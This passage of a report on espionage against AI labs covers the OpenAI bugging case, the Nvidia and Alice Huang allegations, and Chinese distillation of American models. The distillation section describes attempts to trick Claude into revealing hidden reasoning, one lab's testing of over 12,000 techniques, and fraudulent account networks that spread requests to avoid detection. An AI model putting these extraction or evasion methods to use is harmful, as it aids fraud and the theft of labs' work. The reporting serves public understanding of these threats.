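Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail on 19 October, finding a "significant" risk that he would not return to court. The consulate's letter bothered Tse most. A bond is supposed to deter defendants from fleeing by putting their own or their friends' money at risk, which doesn't work if a government will reimburse them. Tse asked whether the Saudis would pay even if he set bail at $10 million, and said the offer seemed like "a blank check".

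In mid-November the defence applied again. It said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026). Prosecutors replied that he still had considerable resources and Saudi ties, and that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete.

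On 24 November, Tse granted release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, adding, "The government doesn't have that." He saw no imminent risk of flight, and the trial was set for January, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获准100万美元保释，将戴电子脚镣居家候审* (2026) ("OpenAI bugging suspect granted $1 million bail, to await trial at home with an ankle monitor").

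The new bond addressed at least part of what had worried Tse in October. Alfozan was to pay $500,000 himself, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). If he fled, his friends could lose a lot of money. He also had to wear an ankle monitor, live at his home in Millbrae, south of San Francisco, and stay in Northern California.

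The consulate's letter and the tickets are evidence of ties to the Saudi government, so the Jerusalem Post went too far in reporting that prosecutors had presented no proof of any. The judge's remark was about spying, and he was assessing what prosecutors could show at a bail hearing, not whether Alfozan was innocent.

The newly disclosed recordings are compatible with the judge's conclusion. They may be strong evidence that Alfozan eavesdropped on a large scale, but they don't show that he did it for anyone else. The espionage theory would be much stronger if investigators found a message from a Saudi official asking for a recording of a particular meeting, or an email to Riyadh with a transcript attached.

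Prosecutors moved to revoke Alfozan's release on 25 November. They argued that he had as little incentive to stay for his trial as when the court first detained him, and cited his extensive communications with Saudi officials. His lawyer said that he was complying fully with the conditions of his release and would not flee. The court scheduled a hearing for the afternoon of 3 December, so the release may already have ended.

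### Spying by friendly governments

If prosecutors ever proved that Alfozan was working for Saudi Arabia, he would have been working for a close security partner of the United States. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former manager at Twitter, another San Francisco company, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia after he accessed private information about critics of the kingdom. Prosecutors also charged a Twitter engineer who had already left for Saudi Arabia. The evidence against Abouammo included payments and a luxury watch from a Saudi official, a far more direct link than anything made public about Alfozan.

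A friendly government can have ordinary commercial reasons to want a lab's secrets. Saudi Arabia is trying to build an AI industry with American technology and expertise. A government negotiating with OpenAI over a data centre would gain a lot from knowing the lowest price the company would accept, or whether it was about to sign with a neighbouring country. An overheard conversation might help more in that negotiation than chip designs would.

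A partner can also get close to a lab more easily. The partner's officials visit as customers or investors, and an employee who stays in touch with them may be doing what the company wants. OpenAI could hardly treat every message from a Gulf royal as a recruitment pitch, but the same message from a Chinese official would probably attract attention much sooner.

A lab hiding a plan from China therefore also has to think about governments that are not its rivals. A partner government that learned of the plan might trade the information, let it slip, or be spied on itself. It might also warn China deliberately if it had investments there or feared that the plan would lead to war.

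## Nvidia's chief executive and an alleged Chinese intelligence recruit

Alfozan allegedly hid recorders to hear what OpenAI's executives said in meetings. Someone close to a chief executive may hear the same things in conversation. In October 2026 the New York Times reported that US authorities had concluded that Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, was passing information to Beijing while developing a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation), according to The Business Times' *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman accused of spying* (2026). Most frontier labs depend on Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang with any crime, and China denies the allegation.

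### What Huang admitted and what officials allege

On 8 November, Jensen Huang emailed Nvidia's staff to say that he had been unfaithful to his wife. In the email, published as Nvidia's *A Message to Our Company*, he named nobody and said of the security concerns only that he supported the board's investigation. Scribner (2026), in *What we know about the mystery woman*, went further, writing that Huang had admitted a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy.

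He testified about Alice Huang under oath at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December. He said they met in 2023 and had a sexual relationship from the second half of 2024 until earlier in 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Alice Huang* (2026), which compiles reports from CBS News, Newsweek and others. He said he had never believed she was a spy, and denied giving her sensitive company data. He acknowledged leaving his electronic devices with her.

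The rest of the story comes mostly from unnamed officials.

| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang | He did, under oath | Admitted |
| The MSS recruited her to learn about him and influence his views on selling chips to China | The New York Times | Anonymous report; China denies it |
| She passed information to Beijing | Unnamed US officials, reportedly citing surveillance | Anonymous report; the contents are unknown |
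| She was in contact with an MSS officer from at least spring 2025 | Intelligence officials briefing congressional staff, according to Newsweek | Anonymous report |
| The MSS told her to begin the affair | Some headlines | The same officials said they had no evidence of this |
| She obtained Nvidia's secrets | No named official | Unproved; Nvidia's board said it had no reason to believe it |

The congressional briefing is probably the best evidence of a link to the MSS, because officials take a bigger risk by misleading Congress than by misleading a reporter. But the account of that closed meeting is second-hand, and Reuters could not independently verify the intelligence allegation.

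If her contact with the officer began in spring 2025, the reported affair had started the year before, and the MSS recruited someone already close to Jensen Huang. Tom's Hardware's *US intelligence believes Jensen Huang had romantic relationship with Chinese spy* called the case a "honeypot operation", which normally means that an intelligence service uses romance as bait. The officials reportedly gave Congress a different account, although the phrase "at least" allows for earlier contact.

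Senior officials have been more cautious in public. According to Inquisitr, CIA director John Ratcliffe said on 5 December that his agency had security concerns about Alice Huang and had referred the matter to domestic law enforcement, but he did not call her a spy. The next day Attorney General Todd Blanche said, "I don't even know that she is a spy," and warned against assuming it.

These positions are compatible because the CIA may know more than prosecutors can prove. Blanche also serves a president who has publicly supported Jensen Huang, so his caution does not clear her. But the US government has made no official attribution.

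### Megaspeed and its chips

Alice Huang's connection to Nvidia came through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power from Nvidia's processors. Megaspeed began as 7Road International, a subsidiary of a Chinese video game developer, and changed its name in March 2023. Huang became managing director, and her own company became the sole owner, according to documents that Scribner attributes to Tesari AI, a national security start-up. Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner that year and later bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips, Bloomberg reported.

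American export rules restrict sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China. A company in Southeast Asia could help a Chinese customer get around these rules by buying the chips and smuggling them to the customer. It could also keep the chips in its own data centres and let the customer use them over the internet, which doesn't involve smuggling. Lawmakers have raised concerns about both practices.

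Megaspeed's main customer was Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Nvidia's sales team appears to have introduced Alice Huang to Alibaba in 2022. Nvidia therefore probably knew from the start that she would be serving a Chinese company. Investigators wanted to know whether the chips themselves were also going to China. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that the United States was investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese customers obtain restricted chips. Singapore's police were also investigating the company. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing.

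It was also unclear who ran Megaspeed. A firm called Swiftdata bought it in November 2023, and Alice Huang soon resigned, but employees told the Wall Street Journal that she kept leading the business. Another employee told Culper Research, an investment firm that bets against companies it criticises, that she was "actually still our boss". Megaspeed has said she left in August 2025.

Singapore's authorities concluded that she had knowingly misrepresented her role at Megaspeed. They found too little evidence that she was involved in suspected false declarations about server purchases. They warned her, barred her from re-entering, and returned her passport when she left the country on 26 February 2026. The home affairs ministry said she "was not investigated for espionage", so Singapore's findings neither support nor weaken the American allegation.

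Nvidia put Megaspeed on its do-not-sell list in June 2025. Megaspeed still received advanced Nvidia chips worth hundreds of millions of dollars over the following months, according to the New York Times. Jensen Huang's testimony suggests how this could happen. Nvidia sells chips to manufacturers, which build them into computers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Huang told senators he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China at this later stage, but said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

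According to the dates he gave, the relationship continued for at least six months after Nvidia decided to stop selling to her company, Megaspeed. That looks bad, but it also shows that the affair did not prevent Nvidia from blacklisting the company.

Smuggling and spying are separate allegations, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. Someone who needed billions of dollars' worth of scarce chips had a commercial reason to befriend the head of Nvidia. The MSS might also approach a Chinese citizen in that business uninvited, and she could find it hard to refuse a meeting. Contact with an officer therefore does not prove that she agreed to spy.

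### The warnings and the resignation

It is unclear when US agencies learned of the relationship. The friendship was hardly hidden, since a photograph released in June 2024 shows the two together in Taipei, and they dined there in May 2025. The officials dated her contact with the MSS to spring 2025, but the agencies may have discovered it much later.

American intelligence agencies raised alarms about the relationship while Jensen Huang continued to have access to President Trump and his senior officials, according to *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026). It is unclear whether anyone warned Huang. He testified that he never believed she was a spy, but somebody may still have told him that she might be. Counterintelligence officers could have had a reason to wait, because a warning to him might have reached her and ended whatever they were learning from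 surveillance.

Nvidia's board seems to have found out late. "I did not volunteer my affairs to the board of directors or the company," he told senators, and said the directors had not asked him directly until recently.

The Financial Times made the relationship public on 6 November. Two days later the board opened an investigation under a committee of independent directors, and Nvidia announced it in a statement that said the board had "no reason to believe" national security or company secrets had been compromised. That was the directors' view before the investigators had done any work. Inquisitr reported that the board "found" no reason to believe it, which makes this sound like a finding of the investigation.

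The board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation on 11 November and gave no reason, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over temporarily. Nvidia announced that the independent directors had hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to run the inquiry. The inquiry stayed open after Huang resigned.

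Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November, less than two weeks after he resigned. According to Nvidia, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him and said that input from "senior levels" of the US government made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump had called Huang twice during his absence, and Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to the board.

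The government's reassurance apparently concerned whether Jensen Huang could safely run the company. It leaves open what Alice Huang learned from him. The board said it would continue its own investigation until it reached a conclusion, but no result was public by 6 December.

### Where the investigations stand

On 6 December, CBS News' *DOJ investigating Alice Huang for potential foreign agent violations, sources say* reported that the FBI was examining whether Huang had broken either of two laws on foreign agents. It described this investigation as separate from the existing one into export controls. The Foreign Agents Registration Act generally requires people who act for foreign interests in the United States to register with the government. Section 951 of Title 18 forbids acting in the country as a foreign government's agent without notifying the authorities. A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo,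 a former Twitter employee, under Section 951.

Neither law requires prosecutors to prove that she took a trade secret, so they suit this case better than the economic espionage statute. A section 951 charge would still require evidence that she acted at the direction of the Chinese government and did so in the United States. The best-known photograph and the last clearly documented sighting of her with Jensen Huang are both from Taipei.

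A trial also looks unlikely soon. Bloomberg reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that she was in Beijing and that Chinese security officials knew it. Dennis Wilder, a former China director at the US National Security Council, told Newsweek that the authorities were keeping her out of contact and stopping reporters from finding her friends and family. A government might do that to protect an agent or, equally, to control an embarrassing story.

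Blanche said that prosecutors had no evidence to charge Jensen Huang or anyone else at Nvidia. Members of Congress are more sceptical. House investigators questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed. Senator Mark Warner said it was "not credible" that Huang knew nothing of chips reaching China. Elizabeth Warren, who will chair the Banking Committee, has indicated that she thinks he lied to the committee and that she might refer him to the Justice Department. These disputes are mainly about chip sales and Huang's candour, so they could damage him badly without showing that a spy learned anything.

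### What someone close to a chief executive can learn

A personal relationship could be more useful to an intelligence service than many files. In an invented example, the head of a chip company comes home from Washington and tells his partner that officials will probably approve sales of a new chip to China in the spring, but that one cabinet member is holding out. A week later he is in a bad mood and says a meeting made no progress. She now knows the likely date, the obstacle and how the negotiations are going. If she tells the Chinese government, Chinese companies can decide whether to wait for the chip, and his company's logs will contain no record of the leak.

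Nvidia also knows how many processors a lab has ordered and roughly when it will deliver them, which is a good clue to when the lab can train its next large model. A rival state could therefore learn part of a lab's timetable from someone at Nvidia who had never met anyone at the lab.

Companies have few defences against this. Ding had to get text past Google's monitoring software, and Alfozan allegedly had to enter a room he was not allowed in. A chief executive's partner needs no account or badge, and the security staff who might object work for the chief executive. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, said that by the time security staff raise concerns, the executive may be "emotionally invested and unwilling to listen".

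O'Neill's warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, and requests to meet influential colleagues. But ordinary customers ask such questions too. Alice Huang would have had good reason to ask when chips would arrive, because her company was buying them. If the MSS recruited her only after the affair began, Jensen Huang may have had no deception to notice in its early months.

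Private conversation is also an unreliable source of intelligence. An executive may rarely discuss work at home, and a source may exaggerate to please an officer who can't check the story. It is unclear whether Alice Huang gave Beijing anything, or whether any of it came from Jensen Huang. Anything she did report could have been gossip, or facts about Megaspeed that she knew from her own job.

The devices he left with her could have given her access to files as well as conversation. An unlocked phone shows messages and a calendar. A locked one reveals much less, but an intelligence service with a few hours alone with it could try to install spyware. There is no public evidence that anyone did. If the devices still exist, forensic examiners may be able to look for traces, which would be firmer evidence than anyone's memory of a conversation.

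The alleged attempt to influence Jensen Huang would be even harder to prove. He argues openly that older generations of American technology should compete abroad where the government permits it. Because Nvidia makes money by selling chips, he would have had commercial reasons to hold that view even if he had never met the alleged recruit.

### How prosecutors proved the case against Yanjun Xu

American prosecutors have proved one recruitment operation by China's Ministry of State Security in unusual detail. Yanjun Xu, an officer in the ministry's Jiangsu branch, targeted aviation companies. In 2017 he helped arrange for an engineer at the jet engine maker GE Aviation to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. Xu met the engineer under a false name, claimed to represent a science association, and paid the engineer's travel costs and a fee.

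The FBI found out and persuaded the engineer to cooperate. Xu then asked him for technical information and a list of the files on his work computer, and proposed a meeting in Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived in April 2018, and Belgium extradited him. In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He received a 20-year sentence but went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024.

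Xu's own messages showed jurors what he wanted and how his requests grew more specific. The evidence also included his false identity, the payment, and records that tied him to the MSS. Comparable evidence about Alice Huang might be a message in which an officer asked what Jensen Huang had discussed with Trump, along with her answer. No such exchange is public. American surveillance may have captured one, but the reports describe only the conclusion supposedly drawn from that surveillance.

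Alice Huang's case would also be harder to prosecute than Xu's. Xu was the intelligence officer, so prosecutors did not have to show that a private person had knowingly agreed to work for China. He sought the design of composite fan blades, a technical secret that an engineer could identify and a court could examine. The engineer cooperated with the FBI, which gave it a witness and let it control what Xu received. Jensen Huang says he never suspected Alice Huang, so he would have had no reason to remember what he told her or to be careful about it.

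## Mass copying of American models through ordinary accounts

A company that wants some of the abilities of an American AI model can open an account, ask the model questions, and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. It doesn't have to cultivate an engineer, as Yanjun Xu did to get at GE Aviation's designs. In 2026 American labs and three US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, often through fraudulent accounts.

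### What distillation transfers

In the simplest form of copying, a developer writes thousands of tasks, collects a stronger model's answers, throws out the bad ones and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The first experiments were small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 bilingual training examples for one of Alibaba's models, according to the Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026).

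The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts and use the grades in further training. Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before it answers, are especially valuable because they teach a method as well as a result. Anthropic shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, so distillers try to trick Claude into revealing the full text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a lab that tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

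Suppose a developer collects a million of Claude's solutions to programming problems and trains his own model on them. His model will probably get better at programming, and perhaps at other tasks that need careful reasoning. He won't get Claude's weights or Anthropic's release plans for the spring, both of which an intruder in Anthropic's network might find. If Anthropic closes his accounts, he keeps the solutions but can't ask Claude about a new problem.

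A rival can distill only the models it can use. Anthropic found no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Distillation therefore gives a rival little warning of what a lab's unreleased models can do.

### How the account networks operate

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that get around this restriction by opening accounts in bulk and reselling access. The services use false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

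Copying is harder for a lab to spot when the requests are spread thinly over many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign allegedly made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each a request and its answer, through more than 3,500 accounts. That is up to about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. In one ten-day period, Moonshot AI allegedly sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. An account with so few requests looks like an ordinary customer's, so Anthropic has to find what many accounts share, such as payment details, timing or nearly identical prompts.

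Some companies allegedly collected Claude's answers without writing the questions themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors. Moonshot secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as the work of its Kimi model, and kept some of the exchanges for training.

### The companies that Anthropic and the US government named

Anthropic published its counts in February and September 2026. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made their own accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

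| Company | Anthropic's February count | Anthropic's September count | Named by the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Yes |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named, no total | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Yes |
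| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | No |
| SenseTime | Not named | Named, no total | No |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Yes |

In February, Anthropic said the three companies together had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover different periods and activities. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

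The agencies accused the six companies of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They also advised American labs to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect a distiller, without telling the customer, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). That could spoil a rival's training data, but a lab that guesses wrong would secretly give an honest customer worse answers.

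### The evidence for attribution

Anthropic said it had attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and in some cases confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity was consistent with its published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

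These are specific claims, but outsiders can't check them without the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and supports limits on chip exports to China. But OpenAI made a similar accusation in February, when it told the House of Representatives' China committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The proxy services make attribution harder because customers share them. Some of the accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

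The models' own answers are weaker evidence. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, described an experiment led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who got Chinese models to drop their usual identities. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then called itself Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 said OpenAI had created it. Training on competitors' answers might well cause this, but so might training on web pages containing other people's chatbot conversations.

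The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies listed models that DeepSeek had supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions, or merged two campaigns. The mistake doesn't refute the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly who copied what.

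The evidence of a link to the Chinese state is weaker still. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a modest claim, since Reuters found the practice described in published papers, patents and job notices. SecureWorld noted that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state had directed or coordinated the campaigns. Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models.

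A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

### Whether it is espionage

Distillation is not in itself illegal, and frontier labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' answers to develop competing models, with some exceptions. Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission. Breaking those terms does not by itself amount to espionage, but a customer who does so can lose the account or face a lawsuit.

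The methods of getting access are harder to defend. Paying with a stolen card is a crime whatever the account is for. Trade-secret law treats misrepresentation as improper, so prosecutors might have a case against someone who used false identities, but they would struggle to show that an answer Anthropic sells to any paying customer is secret. Hidden reasoning traces are more likely to qualify as secret because Anthropic takes measures to conceal them. Economic espionage would be harder to prove because it requires a link to a foreign government. A jury convicted Ding of it, but the judge later acquitted him on those counts for lack of evidence of intent.

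US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. They were open to acting where it involved theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters. Fudan University in Shanghai published an analysis that treats the accusations as an extension of an older American story about stolen intellectual property and a sign that new sanctions are coming.

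American labs are also accused of taking other people's work. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing AI companies for training on copyrighted material. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) adds that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. That comparison is less damaging, because a company that publishes an open model generally expects others to build on it.

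If the allegations are accurate, competitors copied American models without authorisation, partly through fraud. The public evidence does not establish that they were also spying for the Chinese state.

### How much of the gap it has closed

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

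The number of exchanges doesn't show how much copying improved a model, because a few thousand well-chosen answers might help more than a million routine ones. A fair test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with the American answers and one without, and compare them. Only the companies could run that test on their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result.

DeepSeek's costs illustrate the difficulty. The company said training V3 cost $5.6 million, which the agencies called misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data from distillation. The objection is reasonable if the distillation allegation is true, but the agencies gave no estimate of their own.

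Distillation has not removed the need for computing power. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek's V4 was significantly delayed because the company tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips, then had to go back to Nvidia's. A company that relies on copying also depends on continued access to the models it copies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities acquired this way may not last as labs get better at detecting distillation.

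Chinese companies probably save time and money through distillation, particularly on reasoning and programming, while still relying heavily on capable engineers and large computers. How much time they save is unknown.

### What a lab learns from hostile users

Anyone who asks Claude for help with a secret project also reveals it to Anthropic, unless Anthropic has agreed not to keep the data. OpenAI similarly gained a record of the SweetSpecter hackers' work from their use of ChatGPT. *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a hacking operation that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

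The September 2026 report describes military projects, including software that one user built for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. The software had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. Partway through development, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, Patriot missile batteries and major air bases. Anthropic linked the user to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

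Another user in China, who was working on an anti-torpedo system, used Claude to write a proposal of more than 200 pages intended for the Chinese navy. After each draft, the user had Claude play a hostile expert and criticise it. Anthropic's records may therefore include a list of the project's weak points. A third user, who claimed to edit an internal defence publication, asked for briefings on foreign microwave weapons for senior party, military or security leaders. Such requests suggest what those leaders wanted to know and which facts their staff still lacked.

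The distillation campaigns exposed Chinese secrets too. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded to Anthropic's Claude a request containing the specifications, organisational structure and strategic objectives of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme. Anthropic also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and saw Zhipu collecting material on hacking ahead of its GLM 5.3 model.

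This kind of intelligence is patchy. The Taiwan scenario is evidence of what one researcher was simulating, not of a decision to attack. Users also lie about who they are. The one with the anti-torpedo system posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector, and Anthropic could not identify the organisation behind the account. The electronic-warfare researcher was also running a separate model on an internal network, where the most sensitive work may have stayed. When Anthropic banned the accounts, it stopped helping the projects, but it could no longer observe them through those accounts and had alerted the users that they had been noticed.

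American companies face the same risk when their staff or advisers use Chinese models. Anthropic found that conversations from users of DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot had ended up in its systems. Many had come through routing services, which pass a customer's request to one of many models and are popular in the United States and Europe. A consultant who pasted a lab's confidential memo into such a service might not know which company would receive it or where that company would send it next.

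## Official warnings about recruitment and the labs' response

An intelligence service can pay a consultant to write down a lab's secrets. Since 2023, the domestic security services of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have warned about this kind of recruitment.

### The warnings of 2023 and 2026

On 17 October 2023 the heads of the five services appeared together in public for the first time, at a meeting with technology executives at Stanford University. Edgar reported in DIGIT, a technology news site, that the FBI and Stanford's Hoover Institution hosted the meeting. The chiefs accused China of stealing technology and expertise on an unprecedented scale, and advised companies to identify their most sensitive work and concentrate on protecting it. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, told the BBC that Chinese agents had covertly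 approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

On 3 June 2026 the Five Eyes services issued a joint bulletin warning that China's military intelligence services, which are separate from the MSS, were using networking and job sites to recruit insiders. The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* called it the first joint bulletin of its kind and reported that the recruiters had placed thousands of adverts. China has repeatedly rejected such claims as "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

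American counterintelligence officials issued another bulletin in late October 2026, the month the FBI arrested Alfozan. They publish such bulletins regularly. ODNI, the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies, lists 13 from March 2023 to April 2026, on subjects including technology start-ups, universities and the space industry.

### From the first message to the paid report

The FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, the American edition of the June bulletin, describes recruitment in five steps. Intelligence officers or their associates pose as staff of a consultancy, think tank or recruitment firm that claims to be outside China. They advertise for foreign policy or defence analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, and rank the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have sensitive access. They hold any interviews online, and may start asking about the applicant's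 government contacts.

The candidate then writes a trial report on a general topic, such as international trade or China's relations with another country. For further reports, the recruiter says the client needs more privileged information. At some point the recruiter usually moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. Each report pays a few hundred to several thousand dollars, and more sensitive material may pay more. The money can come through PayPal, Wise or cryptocurrency, often from the account of someone the candidate has never met.

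The requests become sensitive so gradually that none looks much worse than the last. The NZSIS statement *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* warns that by the time candidates realise whom they are dealing with, they have often shared things they otherwise would not have. The recruiter could then use the messages and payments to pressure them.

Suppose a former policy adviser at an AI lab answers such an advert. The client pays her $500 for a first report on American chip exports, which she writes using only newspapers. The client then asks what people at the lab think of the export rules, and later which government agency is testing the lab's next model and when the tests will end. She can answer the last question in one line after lunch with an old colleague, and the recruiter then knows roughly when to expect the model.

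The June bulletin is mainly about government and military staff and does not mention AI companies. But its list of people at risk includes academics, journalists, think tank employees and anyone with links to policy or the economy, which covers many of the outsiders a lab talks to. *Professional networking sites and online job platforms* (2026), the release from Canada's CSIS, adds that applicants often have no direct access to classified information, and that even a small piece of information can be useful when combined with more sensitive reporting.

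In January, the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2026) reported that foreign intelligence services were exploiting hiring and expert consultations to target companies cleared for classified work. Spies can apply for jobs at these companies as well as offer jobs to their staff.

Roman Rozhavsky, who leads the FBI's counterintelligence division, has said that online recruitment has largely replaced the methods seen in spy films, according to Steptoe's *FBI warns of evolving tactics in trade secret theft and economic espionage*. That may be true of most approaches, because an officer can send hundreds of messages a day from another continent, but it seems less true for the most valuable targets. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a woman approaching a Google AI engineer at a gym in New York. She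 claimed to come from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him that she was most likely a spy. A second person confirmed his account to the newspaper, but nobody has publicly identified the woman or a government behind her.

### What a warning is evidence of

The agencies behind these warnings know about cases that outsiders never hear of. According to the June bulletin, they have identified people who took part in such schemes, and the consequences included prosecutions, lost jobs and revoked security clearances. The bulletin also describes the method in enough detail, including the names of the payment services, that the description almost certainly comes from real cases. It is therefore good evidence that this kind of recruitment happens and of how it works.

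The five-country warning is weaker evidence of how often recruitment happens or succeeds. A security service has reasons to warn that don't depend on the scale of the threat. A warning takes little effort and may prompt someone to report an approach, which gives the service a new lead. It can also put diplomatic pressure on China and help justify the service's budget. The endorsement of five countries adds less than five independent assessments would, because the five share intelligence and may all be relying on the same cases.

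The timing of the October 2026 bulletin is also weak evidence that anyone hid a recorder at OpenAI. With 13 bulletins in about three years, American officials were likely to publish another that autumn anyway.

The published counts measure different things, and none measures the number of spies. McCallum's 20,000 were people whom Chinese agents had approached, most of whom may have ignored the message. In January 2022 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the bureau had more than 2,000 open investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information or technology and was opening another about every 12 hours. An investigation starts from a suspicion, which may have an innocent explanation or concern an unidentified hacker abroad. There could also be more spies than investigations, since a successful spy may never have been investigated.

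In the 2025 fiscal year, DCSA identified about 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology from cleared companies and universities, up from more than 2,700, according to IANS. But reports of suspicious contacts fell over the same period from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. Companies may have learned to leave out harmless contacts, or they may have become less careful about reporting. The figures cover all cleared industry, so they don't show whether AI companies faced more or less spying.

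A member of Google's security team estimated that suspected honey traps had nearly doubled in a year, IANS reported. That count would also rise if employees who had heard about other cases became quicker to report a stranger's attention.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative shows what can go wrong when officials act on a general warning. Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced it in November 2018, the same day as the charges against UMC and Jinhua. It was meant to focus on trade-secret theft and economic espionage. Over time, prosecutors also charged university scientists with failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions, usually without alleging that they had stolen or passed on secrets.

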